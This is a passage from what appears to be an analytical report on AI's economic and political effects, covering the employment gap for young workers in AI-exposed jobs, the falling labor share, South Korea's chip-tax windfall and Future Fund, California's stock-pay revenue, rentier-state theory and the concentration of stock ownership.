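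They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

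Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, while young workers in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs no more often than before. This is what the first stage of Drago and Laine's "pyramid replacement" would look like. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used usage data from Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. The fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in the first group.

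Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these estimates are not causal, and their size depends on whether education is controlled for. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. It is unclear which figure is more accurate. The pandemic may have left graduates worse prepared, in which case 9 is closer to the truth. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, as it may be, controlling for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

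The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that 13 of the roughly 30 points lost since the mid-2020 peak reversed that boom, and that the other 17 took these occupations below their pre-boom level.

A third problem is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, and part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The evidence is therefore much better for young workers in white-collar industries than for young workers in general.

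### Could remote work be the cause?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think many researchers have blamed AI for the effects of remote work on the hiring of beginners. The jobs AI can do are largely the jobs people can do from home. Remote work makes it harder to supervise and teach beginners, so employers may prefer experienced workers.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler collected records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared occupations with high and low exposure to each. When they tested AI alone, a large increase in exposure (two standard deviations) predicted that juniors' share of new hires would fall by around 5 percentage points by 2025. Remote work alone predicted about the same fall. When they tested the two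 together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also favors remote work over AI as an explanation. Junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as the economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning). A working paper by the Temple University economist Joshua Mask, as described by Temple University (2026), also points to remote work and finds no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

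When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work in the ADP payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap for the most exposed young workers narrowed only from 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted less junior hiring. The disagreement seems to come from the data. Payroll records show whom a firm employs, while Lambert and Schindler inferred hiring from online résumés and job advertisements, which cover more countries but depend on what people choose to post.

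Other studies have found mixed results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found no sign that exposed workers in general were becoming unemployed or leaving the labor force, but the problem could still be limited to young workers. Lambert and Schindler also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

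Both technologies may be responsible. Deming suggests that remote work made junior office jobs easier for AI to take over by breaking them into routine tasks. The next few years should help show which technology matters more. If remote work is the main cause, the gap should level off now that firms have settled into hybrid arrangements. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep widening as models improve, and it should spread to older workers. The gap grew from 15% to 19% in a year when AI improved quickly, which fits the AI explanation somewhat better, but one year is weak evidence.

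Even if AI caused the whole gap, it could explain only a small part of the fall in the labor share. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations at the start of the period. The missing jobs would amount to about 1% of employment. If compensation fell by 1% and output stayed the same, a labor share of 53% would fall by about half a percentage point over three and a half years. The true effect would be smaller, because young workers earn less than average and some of the people who weren't hired took other jobs.

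### How wages can rise while the share falls

A falling labor share does not mean that workers are getting poorer. The average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker:

*wage = labor share × output per worker*

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year and the labor share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. If AI raises output per worker to $130,000 and the labor share falls to 50%, the average wage still rises to $65,000, while owners' income per worker grows from $40,000 to $65,000. At that level of output, wages would fall only if the labor share dropped below about 46%.

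In the United States, output per hour also rose faster than pay in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It grew by 2.1%, while hourly compensation grew by 1.0% after inflation.

Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a lower labor share would itself raise wages. Automation lowers wages directly by reducing workers' share of income, but it also raises them by increasing output. In their model, which effect is larger depends on how much capital each worker has. They estimate that the output effect is larger in all twelve countries they studied, and that the falling labor share produced about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

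That result deserves some caution because it comes from a simplified formula for the whole economy, and the US regression behind it explained less than a quarter of the variation in the data. Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete. They would expect wages to fall if labor's share fell because a few large firms gained market power, since those firms would be keeping more of the income without producing more.

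Citizens' leverage also depends on what workers could stop by refusing to work, which labor's share of income doesn't measure. If an automated port needed only ten crane operators, their pay might be 2% of its revenue, yet they could close it for a week. Restaurant staff receive a much larger share of their employer's revenue, but an owner who can replace them within days has little reason to give in. AI could also weaken workers before it replaces any of them. If an employer can credibly threaten to automate a department, its staff may accept a smaller raise, and payroll data would not record any lost jobs.

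The number of people who quit is a closer measure of this kind of power, since most people leave voluntarily only when they expect to find something better. In September 2026, Americans quit 3.4 million jobs, while employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million workers and had 7.5 million openings, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Workers in general could still leave a bad employer, even with the labor share at a record low. These figures miss the group with the most visible problem, graduates who have never been hired, because they have no job to quit. The figures also don't measure collective action, for which strike results are better evidence.

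### What to look for by 2030

An earlier example set the threshold for the labor share at a two-point drop between the end of 2025 and the end of 2029, which now looks too easy to reach. More than half of that drop had already happened by the third quarter of 2026, and the pre-2019 trend alone would lower the share by more than one point in four years. An average below 50% for 2029 would be much more surprising, because the share would have to fall by about a point a year, roughly three times as fast as it did before 2019.

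To use invented numbers again, the two-point drop might have an 80% chance of happening under gradual displacement and a 40% chance under continuity, for a likelihood ratio of 2. An average below 50% might have a 40% chance under gradual displacement and a 5% chance under continuity, for a ratio of 8. An average that stayed above 50% would be weaker evidence, favoring continuity by a ratio of about 1.6.

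| Reading | Favors gradual displacement | Favors continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Average US labor share in 2029 | Below 50% | 52% or higher |
| Labor share after adjusting for depreciation and customs duties | Falls along with the official figure | Stays roughly flat |
| Differences between industries | Falls most where firms use the most AI, in several countries | Falls about equally everywhere, or mainly in the United States |
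| Employment gap in AI-exposed jobs | Reaches workers in their thirties and appears clearly in national surveys | Closes, or stays limited to the youngest workers |
| Quits and raises in AI-exposed jobs | Decline even while the economy is growing | Follow the business cycle |

The employment gap will probably give the earliest warning, because payroll data arrive monthly and employers can stop hiring long before total compensation changes. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was about 5 points in June 2026, too small to rule out chance. If it grew to the size already seen among the youngest workers, and remained after controlling for education and remote work, it would be hard to explain under the continuity baseline. It would also fit the rentier-state narrative.

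The labor share will take longer to interpret. In 2026 the annual update changed figures as far back as 2021, so the number for 2029 won't be reliable until late 2030 at the earliest.

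## Are governments coming to depend on a few AI firms for revenue?

South Korea's government depends on a few AI firms for revenue, for now. In 2027 it expects to collect more tax from companies than from personal incomes, largely because two makers of memory chips are earning enormous profits from the AI boom. The country's parliamentary budget office expects this windfall to end by 2029. California depends to a lesser degree on technology firms that pay their employees partly in shares. The US federal government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on people. There is no clear case yet of AI money changing how a government treats its citizens.

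### How to measure revenue concentration

Revenue concentration is the share of a government's revenue that comes from a small number of firms, their staff or their shareholders. An analyst chooses the firms, adds up what the government receives through them in a year, and divides by everything the government collects:

*revenue concentration = (taxes on the firms' profits + taxes on their staff and shareholders + direct state income from them) ÷ total revenue*

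Suppose a government collects $100 billion. Three AI firms pay $6 billion in tax on their profits, their staff pay $3 billion on salaries and stock, and their shareholders pay $2 billion on dividends and capital gains. The government also owns part of one firm, which pays it a $1 billion dividend. These payments total $12 billion, so revenue concentration is 12%.

The source of the 12% matters. Revenue from taxes on profits follows sales, often a year late. Revenue from taxes on staff and shareholders follows share prices, and ties the budget to a small number of rich people who could move away. A stake in a company, or a share of its export revenue, makes the government a business partner. This most resembles oil income, because the government earns more when the company does and no citizen has to pay a tax.

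A government's measured dependence on corporate tax can vary greatly with what counts as revenue. South Korea's corporate tax is forecast to make up 37.1% of national taxes in 2027, compared with the OECD average of 11.5% that Drago and Laine use as a starting point. But the OECD counts local taxes and social security contributions as revenue, and the Korean figure leaves them out. On the OECD's definition, South Korea's share would be lower but still unusually high.

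### South Korea's two chipmakers

The finance ministry's budget proposal forecasts 216.7 trillion won (about $160 billion) in corporate tax for 2027 and 180 trillion won in income tax, according to *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (The Korea Times, 2026). Corporate tax last exceeded income tax in 2012, by a small margin. The table combines the ministry's revised estimates for 2026, from *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom* (The Korea Times, 2026), with the yearly figures in Park's *Corporate tax forecast at 200 trillion won next year* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026).

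| Year | Corporate tax (trillion won) | Income tax (trillion won) | All national taxes (trillion won) | Corporate tax as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 103.6 | 128.7 | 395.9 | 26.2% |
| 2025 | 84.6 | 130.5 | 373.9 | 22.6% |
| 2026 (revised estimate) | 136.4 | 152.4 | 478.6 | 28.5% |
| 2027 (budget forecast) | 216.7 | 180.0 | 584.5 | 37.1% |

These shares overstate the role of the two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, because corporate tax comes from every company in the country. In 2025 the two paid 8.47 trillion won, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo, which was only 2.3% of national taxes.

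By a rough calculation, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix would supply about 19% of South Korea's national taxes in 2027 if their profits hold up through that year. The two firms paid about 15.5 trillion won in tax on their 2025 profits, or 17% of a combined operating profit of 90.8 trillion won. Analysts expect them to earn 651 trillion won in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). At the same rate, they would owe about 111 trillion won. The 2027 estimate depends on both years' profits because Korean companies make an interim payment each August and settle the rest of the year's bill the following March.

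The estimate could easily be off by several points. Song (2026), in *Samsung and SK hynix pay 11 trillion won in corporate tax*, reports a forecast of more than 100 trillion won a year, based on a flat 20% rate. But credits for research and new factories can cut the actual bill, as Kwon (2026) explains in *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix's first-half corporate tax*. On the other hand, neither estimate counts the income tax that the firms' employees pay. SK hynix recently gave its staff bonuses worth about 148% of a year's salary, and the finance ministry credits bonuses at chip and financial companies with raising income tax receipts in 2026. (How chip workers bargain for such bonuses belongs with strikes.)

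South Korea is moving quickly in the direction that the rentier-state narrative predicts. The narrative expects taxes on wages to shrink, but South Korea's income tax receipts are on course to grow by 38% between 2025 and 2027. Their share of revenue is falling only because corporate tax is growing even faster. The government would still lose an enormous amount of money if it neglected the country's workers.

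Samsung and SK hynix also supply hardware for AI and do not build frontier models. They sell memory chips, above all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and much of the demand comes from data centers abroad. South Korea resembles an oil exporter in that it taxes a product whose price depends on foreign buyers. But unlike an oil field, which keeps producing with a small crew, a chip industry needs many engineers, a reliable power grid and decent universities. The revenue is also unstable because chip booms end. Corporate tax fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, after a slump in which, as Park notes, the two firms' losses left them owing no corporate tax.

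### Who controls the windfall?

On December 2, 2026, South Korea's parliament approved a Future Fund to hold part of the money. Each year the government will compare its tax forecast with a trend line that rises at the average rate of the past ten years, currently 6.2%. Revenue above the line goes into the fund, and money returns to the ordinary budget in years when revenue falls below the line. The fund should start with 201.5 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 2027 budget.

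*The 201.5 trillion won Future Fund weighs anchor* (Lim, 2026) reports that about 39 trillion won will pay for projects in 2027 that support young people, new industries, the regions and education, and that another 129.2 trillion won will stay in reserve.

The budget minister will have most of the control. Under the government's bill, he manages the fund, chairs the council that reviews its plans, and receives other ministries' applications for money (Kim Beom-ju, *Budget ministry creates the Future Fund and runs it*, 2026). Parliament votes on the annual plan, but the government can change the spending on each major item afterward without another vote. The government asked for the power to change up to 30%. The opposition objected, and the final deal allows 20% (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). Ministers can therefore still move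 up to 7.8 trillion won of the 39 trillion won in projects on their own.

Parliament's finance committee was also worried about the reserve. Under existing law, parliament must pass a supplementary budget before the government can move money from a fund into the ordinary budget during the year. The bill let the government make such transfers from the Future Fund when tax revenue fell short, and report them to parliament afterwards. According to Kim Shin-woo (2026) in *Fears that the Future Fund weakens parliament's fiscal control*, the committee did not think reporting transfers afterwards could replace a vote beforehand.

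The government's August plan would also change who benefits automatically from a boom. Until now, 20.79% of domestic tax revenue has gone to local education offices. The plan would replace this rule with a formula based on economic growth and the number of school-age children. Local governments would keep their 19.24% of domestic taxes but receive nothing from the money that goes into the Future Fund. Together, these changes would move a large part of any windfall from local bodies to ministers in the capital.

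The change is only slightly more likely under the rentier-state narrative than under continuity. It resembles what *The Intelligence Curse* warns about, a government that grows rich from AI and cuts the link between its revenue and its schools. But between 2016 and 2025, grants to schools grew by 64% while the number of pupils fell from 6.62 million to 5.53 million, so a finance ministry would have wanted to change the rule with or without AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to stash chip tax windfall in new fund* also reports official projections that schools will receive 90.1 trillion won in 2029, more than the 85.9 trillion previously expected.

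The fund may not receive new money for long. Lim reports that the National Assembly Budget Office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028, but none in 2029 or 2030. If the projects use 39 trillion won a year, the reserve would last a little over three years. After that, the government would have to cut the projects, borrow, or turn back to ordinary taxpayers for the money.

### California's stock-pay problem

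California depends on income tax from technology company employees, including the tax employers withhold when employees' shares vest. Chas Alamo of the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that such stock pay at a dozen firms produced about 10% of all income-tax withholding in 2025, up from just over 6% three years before. His estimate, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California's growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility*, uses company filings through the second quarter of 2025.

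The dozen firms are Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom, Meta, Intel, Cisco, AMD, Intuit, PayPal, Applied Materials and Qualcomm. Several of them have little to do with frontier AI, and the list omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop it. Withholding is also only part of the state's revenue. If it made up a hypothetical 45% of the total, the tax withheld from these firms' stock pay would make up 4.5%. That excludes the capital gains tax Californians pay when they sell AI shares, which could easily be larger.

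The effect of a crash is probably a better measure of California's exposure than any list of firms. In November 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office forecast a deficit of $2 billion in the new governor's first budget and more than $15 billion a year afterwards. The Los Angeles Times article *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026) reports that yearly deficits would exceed $30 billion through fiscal year 2030–31 if the stock market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes in 2027. Six months before the November forecast, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) had warned that a repeat of the dot-com bust could create a $100 billion revenue shortfall.

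Gabriel Petek, who runs the office, compared finding even $15 billion to canceling every expansion of services since 2019 apart from education. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* reports that the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, used revenue from the AI boom to delay large cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants. Those patients are the clearest example so far of ordinary people whose services depend on AI share prices.

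However, they would lose their coverage because the state had run out of money, whereas a rentier state neglects people even when it has plenty. California's rules also direct the current windfall toward the public. Analysts expect $11 billion more revenue than the state forecast in June. The state constitution requires about $4 billion of new revenue to go to schools and community colleges and another $9 billion to go into reserves, which together exceed the windfall. Voters passed the school rule in 1988, and in November 2026 they let the state save more in good years and made an income tax on top earners permanent. A government that had stopped answering to its citizens would be unlikely to let them set its budget and tax rules.

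### Washington and Dublin

By contrast, the US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, of which corporate income tax provided about 9%. Roughly half came from individual income taxes and another third from payroll taxes, which fall on wages alone. Individual income tax also covers capital gains and stock pay, so not all of it is tax on ordinary work. Although labor's share of income has been falling, the government would still lose most of its revenue if Americans stopped earning wages.

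The US government has started to make deals for a share of chip companies' equity or revenue. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the company. That same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a stronger chip there in return for 25%. These sums are very small compared with the federal budget. If companies sold $20 billion of chips on the 25% terms, the government would receive $5 billion, about 0.1% of its revenue.

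The incentive deserves more attention than the amount of money. Export controls exist to keep powerful chips away from a rival, and a government that takes a cut of each sale has a reason to relax them. Nobody outside the administration can tell how much the money influenced these decisions, because Nvidia had also lobbied hard for access to China and some officials thought selling chips there served American interests.

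Ireland depended on a few technology and drug companies before the AI boom, and its experience is a better guide to how dependence affects a rich democracy. In 2023 corporation tax brought in €23.8 billion, or 27% of the country's tax revenue. Ten corporate groups paid 52% of that corporation tax, or about 14% of all Irish taxes, which is in the same range as the estimate for South Korea.

Irish citizens did not obviously lose influence as this happened. Governments still lost elections, and public spending rose. Like South Korea, Ireland set up a fund to save part of the windfall. But the state was very accommodating toward one of the companies. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple, and the Irish government fought the order in court until it lost in 2024. Irish ministers said they were defending the country's right to set its own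 taxes, and Ireland had already courted foreign companies for decades when they paid it much less tax. Still, the case suggests that firms may gain leverage over a government well before citizens lose theirs.

### Does easy money make governments less accountable?

Most of the evidence comes from oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He proposed that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in return, and that they can also buy support with jobs and subsidies and pay for a larger police force. He also suggested that oil wealth may fail to bring the education and specialized work that help citizens organize.

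Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected to comparing countries with each other, because a country with weak institutions and little industry will depend heavily on any oil it has, and might have been a dictatorship without it. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its dependence on resources grew. Countries generally did not, and in some tests resource income was associated with more democracy.

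Ross replied in a 2014 article with Jørgen Juel Andersen. They pointed out that until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in many producing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and began to collect the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross split the historical data at about that time, they found that oil did hold back democracy in the later period.

How much of the money reaches the ruler seems to be what matters, so Andersen and Ross's reply is the most useful part of the dispute for anyone watching AI.

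Samsung's profits belong to its shareholders, and the Korean government collects roughly a sixth of them in tax. A government that owned a company outright could keep all the profit and choose who runs it. State ownership is therefore a more worrying sign than a rise in corporate tax revenue, even if both bring in the same amount.

The oil evidence is also seriously limited because it mostly concerns countries that, unlike Norway, were already autocratic and stayed that way longer than their neighbors. The Gulf monarchies are a poor guide to the next four years in South Korea, Ireland and California, which have working elections and courts.

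### Would automation leave governments rich or short of money?

Automation could leave European Union governments short of revenue, according to simulations in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026). European governments tax labor more heavily than capital, so the same output yields less tax when automation moves income from workers to owners. The rentier-state narrative assumes the opposite, that AI will give governments plenty of revenue.

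An example with invented tax rates shows the effect. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 60 of it and pay 40% in tax, and owners receive 40 and pay 20%. The government collects 24 + 8 = 32. Automation then raises output to 112 but cuts workers' share from 60% to 55%. The government collects about 24.6 from workers and 10.1 from owners, or 34.7 in total. Its revenue has risen, but has fallen from 32% to 31% as a share of output.

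Whether that hurts public budgets depends on what people expect from public services. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services, initially saving 20% on each task. Output grows by 12%. If services grow as much as people want, the budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output. If governments hold services at today's level, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. The deficit would stay the same if services grew by 7.3%, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

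The result gets worse for countries where foreigners own the machines. Profits that leave the country escape its consumption tax and perhaps its tax on capital too, so the deficit can rise even if services don't grow. Any country that buys its AI from American companies and its chips from South Korea will probably be in this position.

These numbers come from a simulation of mild automation, in which everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work and, in the main version, wages rise. The simulation also assumes competitive markets, which rules out the huge profits at a few firms that would fund a rentier state. With those profits, or with mass unemployment, the result could be very different. *The Intelligence Curse* is about such a world, so the simulation doesn't refute it. But the simulation does suggest that many governments would go through a period of needing more from their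 taxpayers, and by Ross's reasoning, people whom the state needs to tax can demand something in return.

In the longer run taxes on labor have a ceiling. *Position* reproduces a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from them, as a share of GDP:

*maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))*

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as tax rates rise. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and about 18% when it receives 80%. No government would want to tax up to the ceiling, but with capital's share at 80%, most rich countries could not fund their current spending without a different tax.

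*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a 10% rate, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where somebody uses the AI would collect the tax, even if the model runs abroad, which would help with the problem of foreign ownership. Cloud companies, which run models for AI developers, would check the bills. They would first test token counts from outside the model, then fall back on a standard rate for models of that type, and inspect the model itself only if both methods failed.

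The proposal taxes only final consumers and exempts business customers, to avoid distorting AI development or discouraging investment in AI infrastructure. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that work, although it might have paid payroll tax on the staff. The government would have to recover the lost revenue by taxing AI services that consumers buy directly, or through some other tax on what the insurer sells. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no bill for a cloud company to check, and *Position* lists this as an unsolved problem.

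A token tax would also make government revenue more dependent on a few AI firms, which would pay most of the tax. It could still protect citizens if the law passed while they had leverage and gave them a firm claim on the proceeds, as California's constitution does for its schools.

### Has anyone been treated differently yet?

There is little sign that the chip windfall has weakened citizens' leverage in South Korea. The government has promised to spend chip money on housing, jobs and start-ups for people in their twenties and thirties, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to create future fund from chip windfall to spur growth*. Parliament also diverted 4.1 trillion won from the fund to enlarge the 2027 budget, including money for childcare and veterans' allowances. Ministers needed a deal with the opposition and gave up some of their freedom to get it, which is stronger evidence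 than the spending itself, since Gulf monarchies are generous too.

The evidence on firms is more mixed. South Korea's fund will support national projects in chips, data centers and robotics, in which Samsung and SK hynix are among the main investors. These two companies, the country's largest taxpayers, may therefore get some of their money back as public investment, but South Korea was helping its chipmakers long before they paid this much tax. In California, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by technology companies, has argued that the state's safety net depends on a healthy tech industry and that the state should be careful not to overregulate it. But so far California has tried to regulate AI more than any other state.

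An earlier example gave a 50% chance under the rentier-state narrative, and 30% under continuity, that a government would draw a tenth of its revenue from a few AI firms and their staff by 2030. South Korea will probably pass that mark in 2027, but the 30% estimate under continuity now looks too low there. Samsung and SK hynix paid a record 15.6 trillion won in 2019, about 5% of national taxes, after an ordinary chip boom, and a much bigger boom was always likely to produce a much bigger tax payment. Passing a tenth should therefore hardly change anyone's view of which narrative is right.

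The two firms' share of national taxes after the boom would be better evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of their still supplying more than 15% in 2030 is 30% under the rentier-state narrative and 5% under continuity. That outcome would favor the rentier-state narrative by 6 to 1. A lower share would favor continuity by only about 1.4 to 1, because the rentier-state narrative could still come true later or somewhere else.

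| Reading | Favors the rentier-state narrative | Favors continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and SK hynix's share of South Korea's national taxes in 2030 | Above 15%, even after chip prices fall | Back below 5% |
| Tax revenue from wages, after inflation | Shrinks while revenue from AI profits grows | Keeps growing, or falls only in recessions |
| Control of windfall money | Ministers gain the power to spend it without a vote | Legislatures keep or tighten their limits |
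| Spending on schools and health care per person served | Falls while total revenue rises | Falls only when revenue does |
| Treatment of the largest taxpayers | Governments drop investigations or rules after the firms threaten to leave | Governments fine and regulate them as they do other firms |
| Direct state income from AI and chip companies | More than 5% of revenue in a large democracy | Less than 1% |

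Spending on schools and health care is the most important of these, because citizens would feel the cuts. It also changes slowly and is easy to misread. South Korea will have fewer pupils in 2030 whatever happens to AI, so total spending on schools could fall while spending per pupil rises. California could cut health care after a crash even if it still depended on its voters as much as before. The evidence would be stronger if a government had record revenue and a growing number of people in need, but still cut services for them.

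## Who owns the gains when a few AI-linked firms dominate the stock market?

The richest tenth of American households own about 87% of the stock that households hold outside workplace retirement plans, and the richest 1% own about half. A boom in AI shares therefore adds little to most families' wealth and gives them almost no say in how the companies behave. But ownership was just as unequal before the boom, so these figures are weak evidence that AI is taking away anyone's leverage.

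### How concentrated is the market?

A company's index weight is its market value divided by the total market value of all companies in the index. If Nvidia's weight is 7% and its shares fall by 10%, the index loses about 0.7%. Six companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) made up 30.8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, on November 2, 2026, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). Their weight was 30.2% two years earlier, so it had barely changed. The combined weight of the ten largest companies rose from 36.4% to 39% over the same period, but partly because of the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

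South Korea's market is far more concentrated. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up nearly half the value of the KOSPI, the country's main index, on November 25, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh* (2026). That day Samsung fell 9.9% and SK hynix fell 11.1%, which caused roughly five percentage points of the index's 6.2% drop.

The Herfindahl index summarizes concentration in one number by adding up the squares of all the weights, so large companies count for much more than small ones. If 500 companies each had a weight of 0.2%, the total would be 500 × 0.2² = 20. Using weights that Finviz published at about the start of 2026, Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon alone contributed:

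*7.32² + 6.49² + 6.10² + 5.80² + 3.98² = about 182*

Dividing 10,000 by a Herfindahl index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, the S&P 500 was no more diverse than an index of 55 equal-sized companies, and including the 495 or so companies left out of the calculation would lower that number. If Samsung and SK hynix each made up 24% of the KOSPI, the Korean index would be no more diverse than one with nine equal-sized companies.

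The ten largest companies now make up 39% of the S&P 500, up from roughly 19% in 1990 (Frawley 2026, *The ‘Great Narrowing’*) and about 26% at the dot-com peak (MetaTrader). Railroads accounted for an even larger share of the US stock market around 1900, at 63%, according to Bank of America data cited in Hindustan Times' *In 2000, the S&P 500 crashed 49%*. That figure covers a whole industry, so it isn't directly comparable with the share held by ten companies.

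Anyone setting a threshold for 2030 should also name the data source, because sources differ. For July 2026, Chase's *Economic outlook* put the ten largest companies at about 38% of the S&P 500, while *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) put them at 43%.

### Who holds the shares?

The richest 1% of households held 50.2% of household stock in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Federal Reserve figures for the first quarter of 2026 show that households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6% and the poorer half held 1.1%, leaving about 87% for the richest tenth. The data include shares in private corporations, so they cover more than the stock market.

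These numbers can change a lot without anyone trading stock. *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, October 2026) compares the top 1% with the bottom half, but the figures above give a ratio of only about 46. The difference comes from newer second-quarter data, which put the bottom half's share at 0.6%, according to *Felix Nikolas Prehn*, a promotional article in Market Realist. Poorer households would have had to sell nearly half their stock in three months to cause such a drop, so a statistical revision is more likely.

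The figures for every quarter since late 2022 will be revised again. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026), they are extrapolated from the Fed's 2022 survey of family finances. The Federal Reserve (2026) published its 2025 survey on October 9. The Fed took about two months to add the previous survey to the accounts, so a revised series may appear around the end of 2026.

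The longer history offers little evidence that AI has concentrated stock ownership. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles owned 21.2% of the stock in 2002 and 11.0% in early 2019, and their share has risen slightly since. The top 1% owned 52.4% in late 2019, more than they do now. AI has made these unequal holdings worth much more. The richest 0.1%, about 137,000 households, gained almost $4 trillion from the stock market in the year to June 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich*, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis.

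Workplace retirement accounts spread the gains more widely. The richest 1% own only about 12% of the money in defined-contribution plans, such as 401(k)s, where pensions depend on investment performance (1.2% belongs to the top 0.1% and 10.6% to the rest of the top 1%). Only 19.0% of families owned stocks directly in 2025 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*), but about 58% owned some stock in 2022 when the Fed included funds and retirement accounts.

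Pension and sovereign funds also own shares on behalf of people who may own none themselves. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and South Korea's National Pension Service owned roughly 7–8% of both Samsung Electronics and SK hynix in 2025. If AI moves income from wages to profits, citizens with a claim on these funds will get some of that income back.

### Income without a vote

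People who invest in an index fund own part of the fund, but the fund owns the companies' shares, so its manager casts the votes at shareholder meetings. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy from a short list, but few investors will use that choice to oppose a particular decision about AI.

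Public funds can vote their shares, but this does not necessarily give citizens a voice. In 2015 South Korea's pension service supported a merger that helped Samsung's heir secure control of the group. Courts later convicted a former health minister of pressuring the service to vote that way. Norway's fund is more independent, but it usually holds only a small minority of a company's shares. In 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but the other shareholders approved the package.

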